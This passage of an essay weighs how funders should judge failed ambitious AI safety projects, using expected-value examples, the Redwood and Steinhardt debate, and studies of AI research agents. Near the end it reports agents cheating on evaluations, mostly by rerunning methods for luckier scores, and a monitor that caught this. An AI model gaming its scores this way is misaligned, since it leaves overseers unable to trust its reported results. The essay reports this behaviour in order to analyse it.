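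Prieto says that staff at Open Philanthropy made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes, and he wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it. Finding out what happened takes more work, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. That person may choose easy predictions, or give themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. An outsider would be more neutral, but would need time to learn about the project.

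A team that has promised two outside users may spend a month persuading two groups to try its platform when it should be doing research. It may also avoid promising skills that are hard to measure, such as better judgment about which experiments to run, even if it needs those most. A strict stopping point could end a good project just before it becomes useful. The team should therefore be free to revise its record, as long as it keeps the old version and dates the new one.

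Public records can hurt people who took a sensible risk and failed. Sempere kept his assessments of most individual grants private, partly because a bad review might make someone feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. He also worried that some of his judgments were wrong. A funder could keep the records private and publish only the totals, but then outsiders would have to trust the funder's scoring.

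These costs are easier to justify for a two-year project with a large staff than for a grant like Heindrich's. For $11,000, it may be enough to ask for one sentence about the capacity sought and a date when someone will check.

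## When is a benefit noticed only afterwards still a good reason?

A team that kept no advance record may still have built something useful, like the platform in the earlier example. Its members may have noticed the benefit only because they were looking for a defence of the project, but that doesn't settle whether the benefit is real. Suppose an engineer wants the two years to have been worthwhile, and searches the team's records until she finds that the platform halves the time other groups need to collect judgments. Her motive is a good reason for someone else to time the work again. If the second measurement agrees with hers, the platform does save that time.

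This defence is especially strong for exploratory research, because no team can list every benefit of studying something that nobody understands yet. Neuronpedia's founder had a game in mind, so an early proposal could hardly have promised the research infrastructure that Neuronpedia became. A funder who gave credit only for listed benefits would undervalue projects like this, and applicants would soon learn to propose predictable work or list as many benefits as they could.

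Someone deciding what to fund next has little reason to care when the team noticed the benefit. If a new project would take 24 months from scratch but 18 months with a platform built for an earlier project, the platform saves six months, even if the team only thought of this use last week. A funder who ignored that saving to punish the team for not predicting it would lose those six months.

A benefit that nobody foresaw can't have been a reason for choosing the project. It raises the value of what the project produced without making the original decision any wiser.

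### Good bets and good outcomes

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that cost the same. Project A is ambitious, with a 10 per cent chance of a research result worth 100 units, and leaves 5 units of capacity whatever happens. Project B is safer, with a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 10 units, and leaves 8 units of capacity. The numbers are invented, and a unit is any common measure of value to the field.

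| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% |
| Total value if it succeeds | 105 | 18 |
| Total value if it fails | 5 | 8 |
| Expected value | 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15 | 0.5 × 10 + 8 = 13 |

The expected value is the average a funder would get from many projects with the same odds. By this measure A is the better choice, although nine times out of ten it yields only 5 units. In those cases the funder would have done better with B, even if B had failed too, but the funder had to choose without knowing whether A would succeed.

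A's expected value is 100*p* + 5, where *p* is its chance of success. This equals B's 13 when *p* is 8 per cent, and below that B is the better choice. At 3 per cent, A's expected value is only 8 units. Its team can't justify choosing A by citing the 5 units of capacity, because the 8 already includes them.

A team whose ambitious project failed should therefore defend it by the odds it had at the start. If it really had a one in ten chance of a result worth 100 units, the funder chose well. If the team instead says "at least we got 5 units of capacity", it is comparing the project with doing nothing, when the funder could have had 8 units of capacity from B, 3 more than from A.

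Suppose A fails and its team discovers 4 more units of capacity that nobody foresaw. The funder should count all 9 units when it plans its next project. But the original choice looks better only if there was reason to expect more surprises from A than from B. For example, if ambitious projects like A usually produce 4 units of unlisted benefits and safer ones like B usually produce 1, the expected values were 19 and 14, and A was the better choice at any chance of success above 5 per cent.

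A team can cite unforeseen benefits in advance as a reason for a project, as long as the claim is about a type of project and not about any particular benefit. It would need evidence from earlier projects, including those that produced no unforeseen benefits. Otherwise the team could use the argument to justify almost any project.

People can also easily exaggerate a project's odds of success once it is over, and one failure is little evidence of what they were. Suppose a reader thinks project A's chance of success was equally likely to have been 10 per cent or 2 per cent. The chance of failure was then either 90 or 98 per cent, so seeing the project fail should raise the reader's belief in the 2 per cent figure only from 50 to 52 per cent. Even ten failures from ten separate projects with the same odds would raise it only to about 70 per cent. Anyone judging a single project therefore has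 to look at what the team knew, or could have found out, when it started.

### Steinhardt's objection

Redwood's critics and its adviser Jacob Steinhardt argued about this in 2023, after the critics called the injury classifier's failure unsurprising. On a standard test of image recognition, the best-defended models still classified fewer than half the images correctly when an attacker changed them in barely visible ways. Redwood had chosen a harder problem, because its attackers could write any text they liked.

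Steinhardt objected that this way of judging research makes any ambitious programme look bad, and he cited his own experience. People had advised him against many of the projects that became his most successful because they expected them to fail. If the projects had failed, he wrote, those people could have said much the same as Redwood's critics. He accepted that a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but wouldn't have treated that as a reason to avoid it.

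He is right that the failure proves little about the odds. But his successes don't prove much about them either unless we know how many of the projects people warned him against failed. Ambitious research needs some people who ignore discouraging advice, and most of them will presumably be wrong.

The critics replied that Redwood needed a new approach or insight because so many people had already worked on the problem, and that more reading might have supplied one. They did not object to the choice of problem itself, and later edited their post to make this clearer. They recalled a chemist who teased his students for spending a month in the laboratory to learn what they could have read in a day. They also admitted that reading a lot first could backfire, because researchers may then dismiss ideas too easily and learn less from experiments.

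Steinhardt shared some of these criticisms. He thought Redwood could have realised much sooner that its particular methods were unlikely to work, and that it was wrong to pursue two ambitious goals at once. After the first paper, he advised Redwood on simpler versions of the problem. Redwood gave these up after several months of disappointing progress, but he thought one or two months should have been enough. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature. For example, the team spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem in another form. The critics added his point about stopping sooner to their post.

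Another invented example shows why stopping sooner matters. Suppose Project A takes 24 months, but a test in the second month identifies half of the projects like it that will fail and never flags one that would succeed. A project stopped at that point leaves 1 unit of capacity instead of 5. The expected value falls from 15 units to 13.2, but the average length falls from 24 months to about 14, so each month of work produces about 50% more value. A team that continues after failing the test gains only 4 more units of capacity for 22 more months of work.

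If a team argues that a failed ambitious project was worth trying given its odds, a funder should ask two more questions. Could a few weeks of reading have shown that the odds were much worse than the team thought? When did the team first have good evidence that the method wouldn't work, and what did it do then? The skills and infrastructure the project built are a weak answer to either question.

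### How long does capacity last?

The value of capacity also depends on how long it stays useful, and AI systems now write much of the code in some research organisations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Linford's newsletter *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (2026) reports that the company's amended share prospectus now gives a figure above 90 per cent.

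OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates the share of research tasks that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the systems they measured. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code exaggerates productivity gains. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report, notes that OpenAI's success rates can change because staff give the agents different tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, research skills will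 lose their value more slowly than many forecasts imply.

The two projects show how much depends on how fast know-how loses value. Suppose A's capacity is know-how that is worth 1 unit in its first year and loses a fifth of its value every year after that, which adds up to the 5 units in the example over the long run. B's know-how starts at 1.6 units and, losing value at the same rate, adds up to 8. If AI progress made both lose half their value every year, they would add up to only 2 and 3.2 units. A's expected value would then be 12 and B's would be 8.2.

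A was ahead by 2 units before and is now ahead by 3.8, because more of its value comes from the research result. So if all capacity loses value faster, it becomes a weaker reason to choose a project and a weaker consolation if the project fails. But the better choice also depends on which skills a project teaches. If only A's type of know-how lost value faster, A would be worth 12 and B would still be worth 13, so B would be the better choice.

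Skills can also lose their value when an organisation changes direction. The critics described how Redwood temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods, although it didn't intend to pursue that line of research for more than another six months. Some of these people may have gone on to use the methods elsewhere. If they didn't, most of what they learned about them probably soon stopped being useful.

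### Routine engineering

Routine engineering capacity seems the most likely to lose value. Software is worth no more to its users than the work needed to replace it, and agents can greatly reduce that work. If two engineers once needed six months to build a platform like the team's, and agents could now build it in a fortnight, then keeping the old one saves only a fortnight. The skill of writing such software by hand loses value for the same reason.

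But OpenAI's figures vary widely by kind of engineering. Its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Russian report gives 29 per cent for creating the environments in which models train and take tests. Alignment teams build many of these environments, so their infrastructure may be harder to replace than the headline figures suggest. A funder should ask whether an agent can rebuild the particular tool, and could have one try.

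Some know-how about managing human labellers, such as Redwood's contractors, may also be losing value. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* used one AI model to invent situations in which another might misbehave, and an AI judge to score the results. People still have to decide when to trust an AI judge, but much of what a team learned about recruiting and training contractors won't help with that.

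### Choosing what to work on

Chen and colleagues did this work during a fellowship at Anthropic, and their study is also relevant to whether experienced researchers' ideas will stay valuable. They gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users rather than tell them the truth. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

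The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours to work on them. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

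The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winning score was the highest of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents removed 85 per cent of the problem, while six researchers' ideas removed 20 per cent on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

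Another result is more worrying for anyone who hopes research ideas will stay valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. A team might well learn from a failed project which training method to try first, but that knowledge made no clear difference here.

The researchers' advantage may lie in choosing the problem. People decided which ten behaviours the agents should reduce and how to measure them. Before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model answers. The study covers only failures that someone already knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

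Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of work directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often because of tests on poor data. When they got critical feedback, they added caveats and carried on with unpromising work. Steinhardt and the critics had faulted Redwood for stopping too late, and the agents did the same with bad ideas, while also giving up on good ones too early.

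Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for their position in the debate about rapid AI progress. But OpenAI's staff broadly agree that people still have an advantage here. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's safety researchers said that people came up with all the main safety ideas behind two recent models.

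The human advantage in research taste may not last. Anthropic asked several of its models what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course. A model from November 2025 made a better choice than the person 51 per cent of the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgment in general. But they seem to be improving. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now", and one OpenAI specialist who trusted his own judgment was not at all sure it would stay better for long.

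### Checking the results

The August study is also an example of why checking matters. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, and reported that the winning methods largely preserved them. Yet instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the test had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers disclose this in an appendix, but anyone who read only the summary would get too favourable an impression.

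Agents' results may also need checking for cheating, which a monitoring system found in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. To guard against rationalization, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, which the system locked before any result came in. This resembles the advance record a human team could keep, except that it covers the method and not what the work would be worth.

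Skill at checking seems to depend on knowing the subject. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that people feel less able to accept an answer as it stands when the work is difficult, but a follow-up question doesn't show that anyone caught a mistake. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI or have a contract with it.

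The ability to choose problems and check results may therefore keep its value longer than routine engineering skill. This is conjecture, and none of these studies measured what people learn from a failed project. Someone who spends two years on one alignment project gets very little practice at choosing projects but more at checking results, which she may do every week.

As code becomes easier to replace, teams will probably justify failed projects more often by the judgment they gained, which is harder for others to verify than a platform. A funder could test the claim by asking team members to predict the results of finished experiments whose results they haven't seen. It could also hide mistakes in some work by AI agents and see who finds them. The team should be compared with similar people who spent the two years on something else, and with the best AI system available at the time. If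 the system does as well as the team, the funder has little reason to pay for the team's judgment.
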